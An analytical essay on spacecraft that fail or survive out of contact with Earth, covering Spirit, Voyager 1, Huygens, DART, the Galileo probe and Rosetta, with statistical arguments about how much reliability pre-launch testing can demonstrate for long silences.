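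Two wrong settings made this dangerous. One let the map grow until it used up the computer's free memory. The other suspended any task that asked for memory when none was left, although the software should have refused the request. A monitoring program treated the suspended task as a severe error and reset the computer. After each restart, the library built the same map and memory ran out again. Spirit restarted more than 130 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*. The suspended task also held a lock that the shutdown routine needed, so the rover stayed on at night and drained its batteries.

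The project had tested the rover extensively, and staff had rehearsed operating it as they would on Mars. But the rehearsals produced fewer files, and fewer kinds of file, than the real mission. The test rover also started with fewer files than Spirit had on landing, because nobody had reproduced every manoeuvre and radio session of the flight. Reeves and Neilson doubt that anything except a rehearsal of more than 11 Martian days would have exposed the fault, and they consider that impractical for a project that had only three years from concept to launch.

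The test programme may deserve more blame, because data from a shorter rehearsal already showed the leak, even if a crash might have needed a long one. When engineers reviewed the free-memory readings after the failure, they found a clear downward trend. Some developers had also known that the library could take extra memory and had planned to study this before choosing the final settings, but they never completed the work. Controllers missed the warning too, because Spirit had been sending memory readings since launch in a format that the usual analysis tools did not handle.

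When Spirit's signal first dropped out, the team blamed bad weather at the antenna in Australia. It then commanded the rover to send a short tone, which arrived on time and showed that Spirit could still receive commands. Two separate radio systems had failed to deliver data, which suggested a software fault rather than a broken radio. On the third day, telemetry confirmed that the computer was resetting repeatedly. No stored data arrived, so the team suspected the flash memory or the software that managed it.

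Spirit was in the same kind of restart loop that probably ended Deep Impact, but its designers had built in pauses that gave controllers time to intervene. After start-up errors, the software waited 15 minutes before the first reset, 15 minutes before the second and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern. On the 21st day, controllers repeatedly sent a command, processed by hardware alone, that made the software start without the flash memory. The rover started cleanly in this state, which the team called "crippled mode". Controllers had to repeat this every morning while they diagnosed the fault, deleted old files, and finally erased and rebuilt the file system. Normal science resumed on the 33rd day, after a repair that again involved all four jobs.

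Reeves and Neilson think the mission might well have failed without crippled mode. Without contact, the rover would probably have kept draining its batteries at night, restarting when the Sun came up and falling back into the loop.

In April 2004 engineers sent up new software that enters crippled mode automatically after several resets. This rule does not depend on knowing exactly what is wrong with the file system, and the idea for crippled mode dated back to Pathfinder. Engineers could therefore have put some of what controllers did for Spirit on board before launch, as a general response to repeated resets.

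### Voyager 1's failed chip

Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data in November 2023 because of a fault in the computer that packages data for transmission, but the craft could still receive commands. According to Universe Today, controllers sent a "poke" command that made this computer return the contents of its memory. One failed chip had corrupted about 3% of the memory.

The chip had held part of the computer's software, according to JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024). Engineers wanted to move that code elsewhere, but no single free space was large enough. They divided it into sections, adjusted the sections to keep them working together, and corrected every reference to the old locations. On 18 April 2024 they sent the part that packages engineering data, and on 20 April they learned that it worked. In May NASA directed the craft to resume collecting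 and sending science data, Scientific American reported.

Tests in the 1970s could show that the chip worked, but not that it would still work 46 years later. In principle, designers could have given the computer a program to detect bad memory and move code out of it, but that program would have needed spare memory and a way to split code written to stay in one piece. Without commands from Earth, Voyager 1 would have kept transmitting data that nobody could read.

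### When the ground makes the mistake

Huygens had two radio channels, and the successful recovery applied to only one of them. All data from the other was lost, which Pérez-Ayúcar and colleagues attribute to a flight operations error. Work on the ground therefore saved most of the mission's data but also caused the loss of a channel, which the mission could tolerate because the channels were redundant.

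This mistake might still have happened without controllers, because someone would have had to prepare the relay before launch and could have made the same error then. An accidental command to a craft that is working well, by contrast, can happen only if someone is sending commands.

Controllers also lost STEREO-B during a test they had commanded, but without the test the spacecraft would have faced the same resets later behind the Sun, where controllers could not have helped it.

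Even a sensible command can be risky when controllers have no time to check whether it is needed. Shortly before Pathfinder entered the Martian atmosphere, an unexpected message suggested that it might be running an old version of its software. NASA (2013) recounts that controllers had barely ten minutes to send a reboot command, which would take eleven minutes to arrive. They had no time to find out which version the craft was running. If the software was correct, a reboot would have interrupted a healthy computer minutes before entry.

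Repairs bring risks too. After Spirit's recovery, engineers knew that the proper fix was to cap the memory available to the file system. They decided against it because it might expose unexplored behaviour, and because full testing would have delayed other improvements to a rover with a limited life. Instead, the new software removed the entries for deleted files at each start, and controllers agreed to stop all activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes. They also applied the new operating rules to Spirit's twin, Opportunity.

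### What the cases can support

| Case | Why earlier checks missed it | What people did | Likely outcome without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huygens receiver, 2000–05 | No full test with the Doppler shift on the data | Observed, diagnosed and commanded | Loss of 80–90% of the data |
| Pathfinder resets, 1997 | Tests assumed lower data rates | All four jobs | A reduced mission |
| Spirit's memory, 2004 | Rehearsals were too short, and nobody analysed the memory data | All four jobs | Repeated restarts and probably no more science |
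| Voyager 1's chip, 2023–24 | The chip failed after 46 years | All four jobs | Unreadable data for good |
| Huygens's other channel, 2005 | An error in flight operations | Made the error, with no recovery | Uncertain, since the same error was possible before launch |
| Cassini's faulty sequences, 2001 and 2003 | Operators made the errors in flight | Made the errors, then recovered the craft | Neither error, but no new sequences either |
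| STEREO-B, 2014 | Two sensors failed together | Commanded the test, then lost contact | The same risk at every reset behind the Sun |

These cases are all successes, so they can't tell us *g*, the share of otherwise fatal faults from which controllers save a craft. Four rescues out of five such faults would make *g* 80%, but four out of 40 would make it 10%. Engineers write papers about dramatic rescues and newspapers report them, but when Cassini's software dealt with a tripped power switch, the result was an entry in a log. A list of famous operator errors would be just as poor a guide to *e*, the chance that controllers lose the craft themselves.

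These cases also don't apply directly to a spacecraft designed to operate without contact, because teams that expect to stay in contact can leave work until after launch. In Dr. Dobb's *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (1999), Reeves says that engineers always build in the ability to change flight software, partly because projects sometimes cannot finish it in time. A team that knew it could never send a correction might have studied Spirit's memory settings or tested the Huygens link more fully. Such work would lower the chance of an unhandled fault, but it would not have helped with Voyager 1's chip, and it would have helped with Pathfinder only if someone had thought to test a heavier workload.

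### Designing a craft to change after launch

*Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop at the Keck Institute for Space Studies, proposes designing spacecraft around changes made after launch. NASA explored Mars with 22 missions over several decades, and engineers designed later craft using what earlier ones had found. A flight to Mars takes six to eight months, but a flight to Saturn's moons takes about ten years, so the same approach could take centuries there. Under the proposal, one craft, or a few, would make the first survey of a distant world and then adapt to do the follow-up work.

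This would require hardware whose function software can change. For example, software can reshape the beam of an antenna made of many small, separately controlled elements, whereas the beam of an ordinary dish antenna is fixed by the dish's shape. Engineers can also rearrange the circuits of some chips after launch. Past missions have adapted only when they had to. When the OSIRIS-REx probe reached Bennu, the asteroid's surface was much rockier than expected. The team judged the planned laser-based navigation too risky for the touchdown and used an experimental camera-based method instead.

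Ono and colleagues accept that traditional verification does not suit a craft like this, because its requirements may change during the mission. They would rely more on validation across many scenarios, each specifying a reason for change, the craft's state at that point, and the state or behaviour it should reach. They hope that a craft able to adapt to a rich enough set of scenarios will also adapt to similar ones that nobody anticipated, but they acknowledge that this is an assumption and does not guarantee success.

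The number of possible configurations would also grow quickly. If ten parts of a craft each had four settings, the craft would have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible configurations. Engineers could test only a small fraction of them in realistic conditions, and each software update could add more.

Contact with Earth makes this problem easier, because people can decide which new configuration the mission needs and test it before they send it. Cassini's operators, for example, saw the plume of Saturn's moon Enceladus and then decided to fly the spacecraft through it several times. But Ono and colleagues argue that delays, limited bandwidth and gaps in contact will make it increasingly impractical to command such flexible craft from the ground. They propose onboard intelligence that chooses configurations and revises the science plan. They compare its development to that of a PhD student who at first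 depends on advisers and later becomes an independent researcher.

Their proposal covers both changes that engineers can check on Earth first and changes that a craft makes on its own during a silence. Pathfinder's engineers could try their correction on a duplicate and ask the software's maker about side effects before the lander ran it. Nobody on Earth can make those checks if a craft rewrites its own plan or software while out of contact. Engineers would have to verify before launch the process the craft uses to make changes, without knowing which changes it will make.

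## What happened when no command could be sent at all?

Some spacecraft are designed to fly a whole phase of their mission, or all of it, with no possibility of a command from Earth. Of three such flights, the one with the shortest silence had the worst result. NASA's DART craft, which could not receive commands, hit its target satellite less than 11 hours into its mission in April 2005. Two much longer silences ended well. The Galileo mission's atmospheric probe coasted towards Jupiter for five months in 1995 with only a timer and some switches powered, and Europe's comet probe Rosetta hibernated for 31 months from June 2011.

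### DART's eleven hours

DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, was meant to approach MUBLCOM, an old military communications satellite in Earth orbit, and manoeuvre near it without help from the ground. According to FlightGlobal, the whole mission was to last 24 hours and bring DART to within 5 metres of the satellite. The DART that NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022 was a different spacecraft.

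NASA withheld the full investigation report because of arms-export rules, but it published a summary, *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*. DART's designers left out a command link because they thought this fitted the aim of demonstrating autonomy. They could still have demonstrated autonomy with a link that controllers used only if the flight went wrong.

DART met every objective of its first eight hours, although controllers noticed irregularities in its navigation. As it left a holding orbit about 40 km behind the MUBLCOM satellite, they saw that it was using far more fuel than expected and realised that the mission would probably end early, but they could not send it commands. DART hit the satellite, and 3 minutes and 49 seconds later it began its programmed departure because its software had calculated that the fuel was nearly gone. Controllers did not know about the collision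 at the time.

MUBLCOM survived. The impact pushed it into a higher orbit and triggered an automatic reset, after which it worked again. DART fully or partly met 11 of its 27 objectives, but none of the 14 for manoeuvring close to the satellite, which was the purpose of the flight.

### From a speed error to a collision

Navigation software like DART's predicts where the craft should be, measures where it seems to be, and combines the two. In the simplest form of the calculation,

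new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

where *K*, the gain, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the software's figure for speed is wrong by *b*, and it updates its position every *s* seconds. Between updates the prediction drifts by *b* × *s*, and each update removes a fraction *K* of the accumulated error. If the measurements are accurate, the gap between prediction and measurement settles at about

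*b* × *s* ÷ *K*

With a speed error of 0.6 m/s and one update a second, a gain of 0.1 would hold the gap to 6 metres, but a gain of 0.01 would let it grow to 60. These gains are invented and DART's real calculation was more complicated, but its gain was also too low for the error it had to correct. The result was a cycle:

1. The estimated and measured positions differed by more than a preset limit, so the software discarded its estimate.
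2. It started a new estimate from the readings of the main GPS receiver, whose velocity was consistently wrong by about 0.6 m/s.
3. Because of the low gain, the measurements could not pull the new estimate back into line, and the gap grew again.
4. The gap passed the limit, and the software returned to step 1.

This happened about 220 times in 11 hours, or once every three minutes. Meanwhile, the guidance system was working from wrong figures and kept firing thrusters to correct the craft's path, which used the fuel.

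The navigation errors also stopped DART from measuring its distance to the satellite, MUBLCOM. Its laser sensor for the close approach was meant to give only MUBLCOM's direction at first and then, from 200 metres, its distance and orientation too. To switch on the full measurements, DART had to fly through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, 200 metres behind the satellite. It missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. The sensor kept giving increasingly accurate directions, so DART steered straight at MUBLCOM without an accurate distance.

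DART's collision-avoidance program activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before the impact, but it used the same navigation data as the guidance system. When DART hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 m/s, its software had calculated that the satellite was 130 metres away and that DART was backing away at 0.3 m/s. STEREO-B's failed gyroscope had similarly given its software wrong data. DART's engineers had analysed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working completely, but not if it worked badly. The investigation board recommended that future craft of this kind have a collision sensor independent of their main navigation.

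### Why testing did not stop it

The GPS receiver met its requirement, which allowed a velocity error of up to ±2 m/s. The navigation software was supposed to tolerate that much error but could not handle a third of it. Engineers could have discovered this by simulating a velocity error, but their simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly.

Someone had changed the software's reset logic to use the receiver's velocity reading, but had not adequately documented the change. Most of the team believed that the software did not use the reading, so the people who tested the receiver and built its simulation saw no need to correct the error in that reading or model it.

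After most of the tests with real flight hardware, engineers found that one of their simulation models lacked a unit conversion. They corrected it, and new simulations suggested that a lower gain would improve the close approach, so they lowered it. Relying more on the prediction would probably look like an improvement in a simulator with perfect velocity readings. The launch was near, so the team did not test the new setting properly on the flight hardware and software. The board later showed that the original gain would have broken the cycle of resets.

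Ordinary verification could therefore have caught these faults. NASA's safety office blamed a failure to follow the agency's existing engineering requirements. Scott Croomes, who chaired the investigation, also said that the designers had ignored the advice of experts they were paying. Malik's *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft’s Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006) quotes him telling reporters, "This almost worked". Removing any one of the immediate causes would have prevented the mishap.

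Like the Huygens radio fault, this is poor evidence about what thorough verification can achieve, and better evidence about what a project under pressure will do. NASA had chosen DART as a low-budget, high-risk demonstration, and the design could not tolerate a single fault. The flight became more important to NASA as its exploration plans changed, and the cost rose from a proposed $47 million to $110 million, but risk management did not keep up.

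A command link might have prevented the collision, even if it did not save the mission. Signal delay in low Earth orbit is a small fraction of a second, so the main limits would have been antenna coverage and time for diagnosis. Controllers had at most a few hours between the first signs of trouble and the impact. Pathfinder's engineers took nearly 18 hours to diagnose their lander's resets, so DART's controllers probably could not have found the faulty gain in time. But with a link, they could have ordered the craft to back away without understanding the fault. That might also have given them time to find it, if the fuel had lasted.

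### The Galileo probe's coast to Jupiter

NASA's Galileo orbiter carried its atmospheric probe for almost six years, while controllers could check the probe through a cable. They gave it a last full check in March 1995. Before releasing it in July, they set the timer that would wake it. A cutter then severed the cable, small explosive charges opened the nuts holding the probe, and three springs pushed it away, in the sequence that JPL's *Galileo to Release Jupiter Atmospheric Probe* sets out.

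From then on, only the timer and the switches that would sense deceleration had power. After 147 days, on 7 December 1995, the probe entered Jupiter's atmosphere. The timer had woken it six hours earlier. A program in read-only memory ran the descent. In the deployment timeline in Design News (1997), the pilot parachute opens 1.8 minutes after arrival, and within about 20 seconds the rear cover comes off, the main parachute opens and the heat shield is released.

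The parachute opened 53 seconds late. The engineers' best guess was that someone had wired two deceleration switches backwards, according to Aviation Week's *G-Switch Suspect in Galileo Glitch*. One switch was designed to turn on at 6 g (six times Earth's gravitational acceleration) and off at 4.5 g, and the other to turn on at 25 g and off at 20 g. If, for example, the countdown to the parachute should have begun when deceleration fell to 20 g, swapping the two switches would have delayed it until 4.5 g.

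The probe still returned 58 minutes of data, though it began its parachute descent deeper in the atmosphere than planned. This was partly luck, since a mistake that opened the parachute early, at a much higher speed, might have destroyed the probe. Pre-launch testing had caught a different parachute fault. *Galileo Parachute System modification program* describes how the main parachute opened too slowly in the first drop test of the whole system, so engineers changed its design and the order of events, then repeated the test successfully. To find crossed switches, they would have needed to check that the right signal reached the computer at each level of deceleration.

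A command link would not have helped with the late parachute, because nobody could have rewired the probe in flight and signals took too long to arrive. When the probe was released in July, a signal took 37 minutes to travel between Galileo and Earth, so a round trip would have taken longer than the probe's entire transmission. By December, Jupiter was even farther away.

### Rosetta's 31 months

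Rosetta ran on solar power, and its route to comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko took it as far as 5.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. *Rosetta Enters Hibernation* (Ferri, Accomazzo and colleagues, 2011) explains that the spacecraft's panels could not power all its systems beyond 4.5 times the Earth's distance. Controllers therefore put Rosetta into hibernation on 8 June 2011, with its panels facing the Sun. It spun slowly to stay stable, with little running except its computer and several heaters that switched on and off automatically.

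The craft may still have been able to receive commands during hibernation. ESA's status reports on the hibernation mode describe the communications subsystem as switched off, but ESA's *Life and survival in deep space* lists the radio receivers and command decoders among the few systems that stayed on. Even if a command could have got through, the craft sent nothing to Earth, so controllers could not have known that it needed one.

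The ground team had prepared thoroughly for hibernation. In the year before it began, they dealt with a leak in the thruster system and worsening friction in two of the flywheels that control the craft's orientation. When two thrusters malfunctioned and interrupted a major manoeuvre, the team changed settings in the onboard software and completed the manoeuvre.

They had also rehearsed in flight. For a week in January 2010, Rosetta flew in hibernation mode with a transmitter on so that controllers could watch it for about eight hours a day. ESA's *No. 128* (2010) reports that the spacecraft woke itself as planned, although another safe mode interrupted its recovery. Its spin slowed by about 0.0002 degrees a second each day. At that rate, a spin of about 4 degrees a second would have slowed by only about 0.2 degrees a second over the 957 days of the real hibernation.

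Rosetta's timer went off at 10:00 GMT on 20 January 2014. The spacecraft then had to warm its star trackers, stop its spin, turn its panels to the Sun, work out its orientation from the stars, point its antenna at Earth and switch on its transmitter. Ferri (2016) recalls in *Rosetta* that mission control expected a signal between 17:30 and 18:30 GMT. It arrived at 18:18, after Rosetta had put itself into safe mode, as planned.

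The signal came 18 minutes later than the team had hoped because the computer had rebooted at the start of the wake-up. It had also rebooted unobserved in 2012, because background programs had kept running during hibernation and gradually filled its buffers. A one-week rehearsal was probably too short to reveal this problem, as Spirit's rehearsals had been. Neither reboot stopped the craft from waking.

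Rosetta had more trouble in a few days near its comet than in those 31 months. In May 2016, about 5 km from the surface, its star trackers apparently mistook dust for a star. The craft pointed the wrong way, went into safe mode and lost contact for nearly 24 hours. Its star trackers then got stuck in a mode and needed specific commands to recover. Controllers had no signal showing whether Rosetta could receive the commands, but they sent them anyway and regained contact, ESA reported. Without commands from the ground, a craft near the comet would probably have been lost.

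### Length of silence or number of decisions?

| | DART, 2005 | Galileo probe, 1995 | Rosetta, 2011–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | Under 11 hours to the collision | 147 days, then the descent | 957 days |
| What the craft had to decide | Continual steering, with about 220 navigation resets | When to wake and when to start the parachute sequence | When to switch heaters, then a short wake-up sequence |
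| Surroundings | Familiar orbit, but a target whose distance it had to measure | Empty space, then an atmosphere that no craft had entered | Empty space on a well-predicted path |
| Earlier time under ground oversight | None with commands | Almost six years | More than seven years |
| What went wrong | Navigation, fuel use and collision avoidance | Parachute 53 seconds late | Two reboots and a short delay |

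The length of the silence alone does not explain these outcomes well. The three craft spent about 1,104 days out of reach in total, and DART was out of reach for less than half a day. If all three had faced the same constant risk of failure per day and exactly one had failed, the chance of it being DART would be about one in 2,400. This calculation treats three very different craft as alike, so it rules out only the simplest version of that explanation. Long silences do bring their own faults, as Rosetta's reboots show. The alternative to ending Rosetta's mission in 2016 was an even longer hibernation, and Ferri gives the risks of that, along with ageing equipment and falling fuel, as reasons for stopping.

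The number of decisions looks like a better explanation if the count includes only decisions that rely on an estimate the craft cannot check independently and that leave little time to undo a mistake. DART made hundreds of these. A wrong estimate led to a wrong thruster firing, and the software checked the result using the same faulty navigation. The Galileo probe made very few, and it went wrong at the main one, starting the parachute sequence. Rosetta's heater control falls outside this count. A single heater switching once an hour would have switched about 23,000 times during the hibernation, far more often than DART reset its navigation, but if a heater switches off too early, a sensor registers the drop in temperature and the heater can come back on before anything freezes.

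How well engineers knew the surroundings does not consistently predict which missions succeeded either. Rosetta's path was so predictable that after 31 months its navigators knew its position to within 2,000 km at a distance of 807 million km, according to ESA's *Rosetta wide awake as check-up continues* (2014). But the Galileo probe succeeded in an atmosphere that nobody had sampled before, while DART failed in ordinary Earth orbit because of errors in its own design. Rosetta's trouble in 2016 is the closest thing to a controlled comparison because it involved the same craft and operators, although the craft was several years older by then. Near the comet, it had to steer by its star trackers in dust that could cause tracking errors.

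Three cases can't settle the question, because there are more explanations than cases. DART faced the most difficult decisions, but it also had a small initial budget, a rushed final change and an inexperienced team. The other two went silent after controllers had spent years learning how they behaved and, in Rosetta's case, repairing it. STEREO-A's survival behind the Sun fits the same pattern, since its team had already improved its protection in flight. To separate these causes, researchers would need examples of well-tested craft that made many difficult decisions alone from the start.

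Rosetta's designers avoided the problem by keeping difficult decisions out of the silent period. The spacecraft hibernated while crossing empty space and did its work at the comet in regular contact with the ground. Designers cannot do this when the work itself has to happen out of contact, as it did on DART.

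## How much reliability can testing before launch demonstrate?

DART's engineers could have found its faults with ordinary tests. A better-run project might pass all of those tests and still have weak evidence that its craft would work through a long silence, because a test gives little information about periods much longer than the test. To show with 95% confidence that a craft has at most a 1% chance of failing during a silence, engineers need failure-free testing about 298 times as long as the silence. That means 298 days for a 24-hour mission and nearly 3,000 years for a ten-year silence. Simulation and earlier evidence can greatly shorten the testing, but both depend on assumptions that the tests cannot check.

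### The failure-free testing bound

Suppose that a system fails at random, at a constant rate of *λ* failures an hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*λt*). A high rate makes a long run without failures unlikely, so such a run is evidence against high rates. To get a bound, engineers choose a confidence level *C* and rule out every rate that would give a failure-free run less than 1 − *C* of the time. The highest rate left satisfies e^(−*λt*) = 1 − *C*, so

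*λ* ≤ −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *t*

If a system runs for *t* hours without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/*t* per hour at 95% confidence, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. A thousand hours without a failure therefore show only that the system fails, on average, no more than about once every 334 hours.

A ten-year silence lasts 87,660 hours. For a 1% chance of failure in that time, 1 − e^(−87,660*λ*) must equal 0.01, which gives a rate of 1.147 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. The testing must then last

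*t* = 2.996 ÷ (1.147 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 26.1 million hours ≈ 2,980 years

Showing that a 24-hour mission, the planned length of DART's, meets the same target takes about 7,150 hours of failure-free testing. The table gives the failure-free testing needed at 95% confidence for three lengths of time without ground contact.

| Silence | At most 10% chance of failure | At most 1% | At most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
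| 24 hours | 28 days | 298 days | 8.2 years |
| 957 days, as for Rosetta | 75 years | 781 years | 7,850 years |
| 10 years | 284 years | 2,980 years | 29,900 years |

One failure during testing raises the test time required for the 1% target from 298 times the length of the silence to about 472 times, even if engineers leave the software unchanged. If they repair it, strictly speaking they should restart the test from zero, because the repaired software is a new program.

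Some systems make separate decisions instead of running continuously. If each decision has a chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that *n* decisions in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that *p* is at most 1 in 1,000, engineers need 0.999ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which takes 2,995 test decisions without an error.

But a craft that makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. To show that the risk for the whole mission is no more than 1%, engineers need about 298 failure-free trials for every decision the craft makes. A craft with ten critical decisions needs about 2,980 trials, and one with 1,000 needs about 298,000.

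### Two arguments from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) studied a civil aviation target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows more than ten.

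"Ultrareliability" means a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. A 1% risk of failure over ten years works out to 1.15 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just above that limit, although 1% sounds far less strict than an airliner's target.

Engineers usually repair faults as they test, so they might try to predict a program's final reliability from the trend in its failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

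Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining faults cause failures less often, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In test data from a command and control system, a nearly 12-fold increase in total testing time raised the estimated average time to the next failure only 3.6-fold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Each such fault would have a 0.2% chance of causing an error during ten years without contact, so five of them would use up the whole 1% allowance.

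Littlewood and Strigini conclude that better statistics cannot solve the problem, because there is too little evidence. A system might be extremely reliable without anyone being able to demonstrate it before use. The aviation software guidance of the time dealt with this by asking for good development practice and setting no numerical target for software errors. IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that, according to the standard itself, such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

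Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on demonstrable reliability, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reply that they never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

### Three assumptions behind the numbers

The bound assumes a constant failure rate, but several of the spacecraft faults described earlier had rates that changed over time. Spirit's files built up over weeks, Rosetta's buffers filled during hibernation, and Deep Impact probably failed on a particular date. When the rate changes, the combined hours of many short tests are not evidence about one long flight. Suppose a fault always strikes on day 100. Engineers could run 11,000 tests of 99 days each, or 26 million hours, and never see it. Butler and Finelli note that with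 a changing rate, engineers would have to measure reliability separately for each stage of the mission, starting each test in a state the system might really have reached by that stage. That would take even more testing.

Trials also have to be independent. If engineers make 3,000 trials by slightly varying each of 30 situations 100 times, they may have little more evidence than 30 trials would give. Thirty successes show only that the system fails at most about one time in ten. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows through a conservative analysis that, when the other evidence is weak, a growing run of successes can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in the claimed reliability. This is plausibly because the successes may be stronger evidence that the tests resemble one another than that the software works.

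The most demanding assumption is that the tests resemble flight. A program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. Engineers cannot make up for this by testing under harsher conditions. If a beam holds far more than its working load, they can be confident that it will hold the working load, but software usually fails on a particular combination of events, which a heavier load may never produce.

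### Testing faster than real time

A computer can simulate many hours of flight in one hour. At 1,000 times real speed, 100 computers would simulate 26 million hours in about 11 days. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test took a tenth of a second, testing to their aviation target would take 1.14 million years for software that handles ten inputs a second, but 32 years for software that handles one an hour. They expected little benefit from faster testing in practice, because real-time software usually uses most of its computer's capacity and testers have to check every answer.

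Computers have become much faster since then, and spacecraft software often suits this method better than an aircraft's flight controls do. A hibernating craft makes few decisions an hour, moves on a predictable path and often has an old, slow processor that a modern computer can emulate. Engineers could run the actual flight code through every date in a ten-year silence, with a simulated part failing at a different moment in each run. This would be a good way to find clock overflows, memory leaks and rules that interfere with each other. But a simulation that skips idle time to save effort will miss faults like the one that filled Rosetta's buffers.

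Simulated hours are much weaker evidence about anything the simulator leaves out. Let *s* be the chance that the spacecraft meets a fatal condition missing from the simulator, and *r* the risk from the conditions it includes. The total risk is about *s* + *r*, and more simulation can lower only the estimate of *r*. If *s* is 2%, a billion simulated hours without a failure will not reduce the total to 1%. DART's simulator had perfect velocity readings, so more runs would not have exposed the navigation fault.

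Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but argue that the main doubts now concern the software that feeds in the test cases and the "oracle" that decides whether each answer is right. Nobody can read 26 million hours of output, so the oracle has to be a program too. If its programmers misunderstood the mission in the same way as the flight software's programmers, it will pass the wrong behaviour every time.

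To reduce *s*, engineers have to compare the simulator with real hardware and with data from earlier flights. That work happens in real time, as does most testing of how parts age.

### Starting from what engineers already know

The testing bound uses only test results, but engineers usually know something about a system beforehand. Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises those probabilities as results come in.

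Littlewood and Strigini first tried a prior that treats all failure rates alike. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is then

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After one failure-free year, a system has a 50% chance of surviving another year and a 9% chance of surviving ten. A 99% chance of surviving ten years requires 990 failure-free years. The earlier bound of 2,980 years is higher because it requires 95% confidence that the failure rate is low enough, whereas the 990-year figure only requires the chance of survival, averaged over all possible failure rates, to be 99%.

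A more favourable prior would shorten the testing, but the assessor needs grounds for it. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to conclude from 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. The assessor must already give it a 46% chance before the test begins, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

The record of similar systems is one source of prior evidence. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance of success next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92%. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes, and few kinds of spacecraft have flown that often. The earlier projects also have to be alike, which is doubtful when every mission's fault protection has a different design.

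Evidence about the same software in another setting also has limits. In a self-driving car example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting give 84% confidence. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raises this only to about 90%, and more of these would add very little, because the assessor's initial assumptions limit how much they can raise confidence.

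### Assuming the worst about the prior

Assessors can seldom justify a complete prior. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, ask them for one number only: the probability *P* that the software has no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. The method then assumes whatever failure rate would make the prediction worst if the software does have such a fault. Statisticians call this conservative Bayesian inference. With *a* years of failure-free testing and a silence of *f* years, the predicted chance of survival is the lowest value, over all rates *λ*, of

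[*P* + (1 − *P*)e^(−*λ*(*a* + *f*))] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)e^(−*λa*)]

This is their formula, adapted from separate uses to continuous running. For a ten-year silence and a 99% chance of survival, it gives these testing times:

| Initial probability that the software is fault-free | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 272 years |
| 90% | About 34 years |
| 95% | About 14 years |
| 99% | None |

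If the software has a 90% chance of being fault-free before testing, the worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 37 years. A more frequent fault would probably cause a failure during the test, and a rarer one would probably not cause any during the silence. Software with the worst-case fault has a 40% chance of passing a 34-year test, so a pass lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 4%. If present, the fault has a 24% chance of causing a failure during the silence, which makes the total risk about 1%.

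Thirty-four test benches could complete this in a year if the failure rate is constant, so the method can make an otherwise impossible requirement achievable, though expensive. But the result depends heavily on *P*, and Strigini and Povyakalo admit that the evidence needed to support it is not widely available. A project would need records of how often similar software, developed and checked in the same way, later turned out to have dangerous faults. The design faults on Huygens, Pathfinder, Spirit and DART make 90% look generous for complex spacecraft software, although those missions are well known partly because things went wrong.

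A single relevant failure also invalidates the argument, because *P* drops to zero. That seems right, since the argument rested on the software having no faults. Even with a good record, the judgement made before operation can be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how badly such assessments can fail.

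Poor records can mislead even a cautious assessor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. They found that conservative use of these logs could still make the software look dangerously better than it was. Spacecraft monitors can fail in the same two ways, so test records should distinguish between them.

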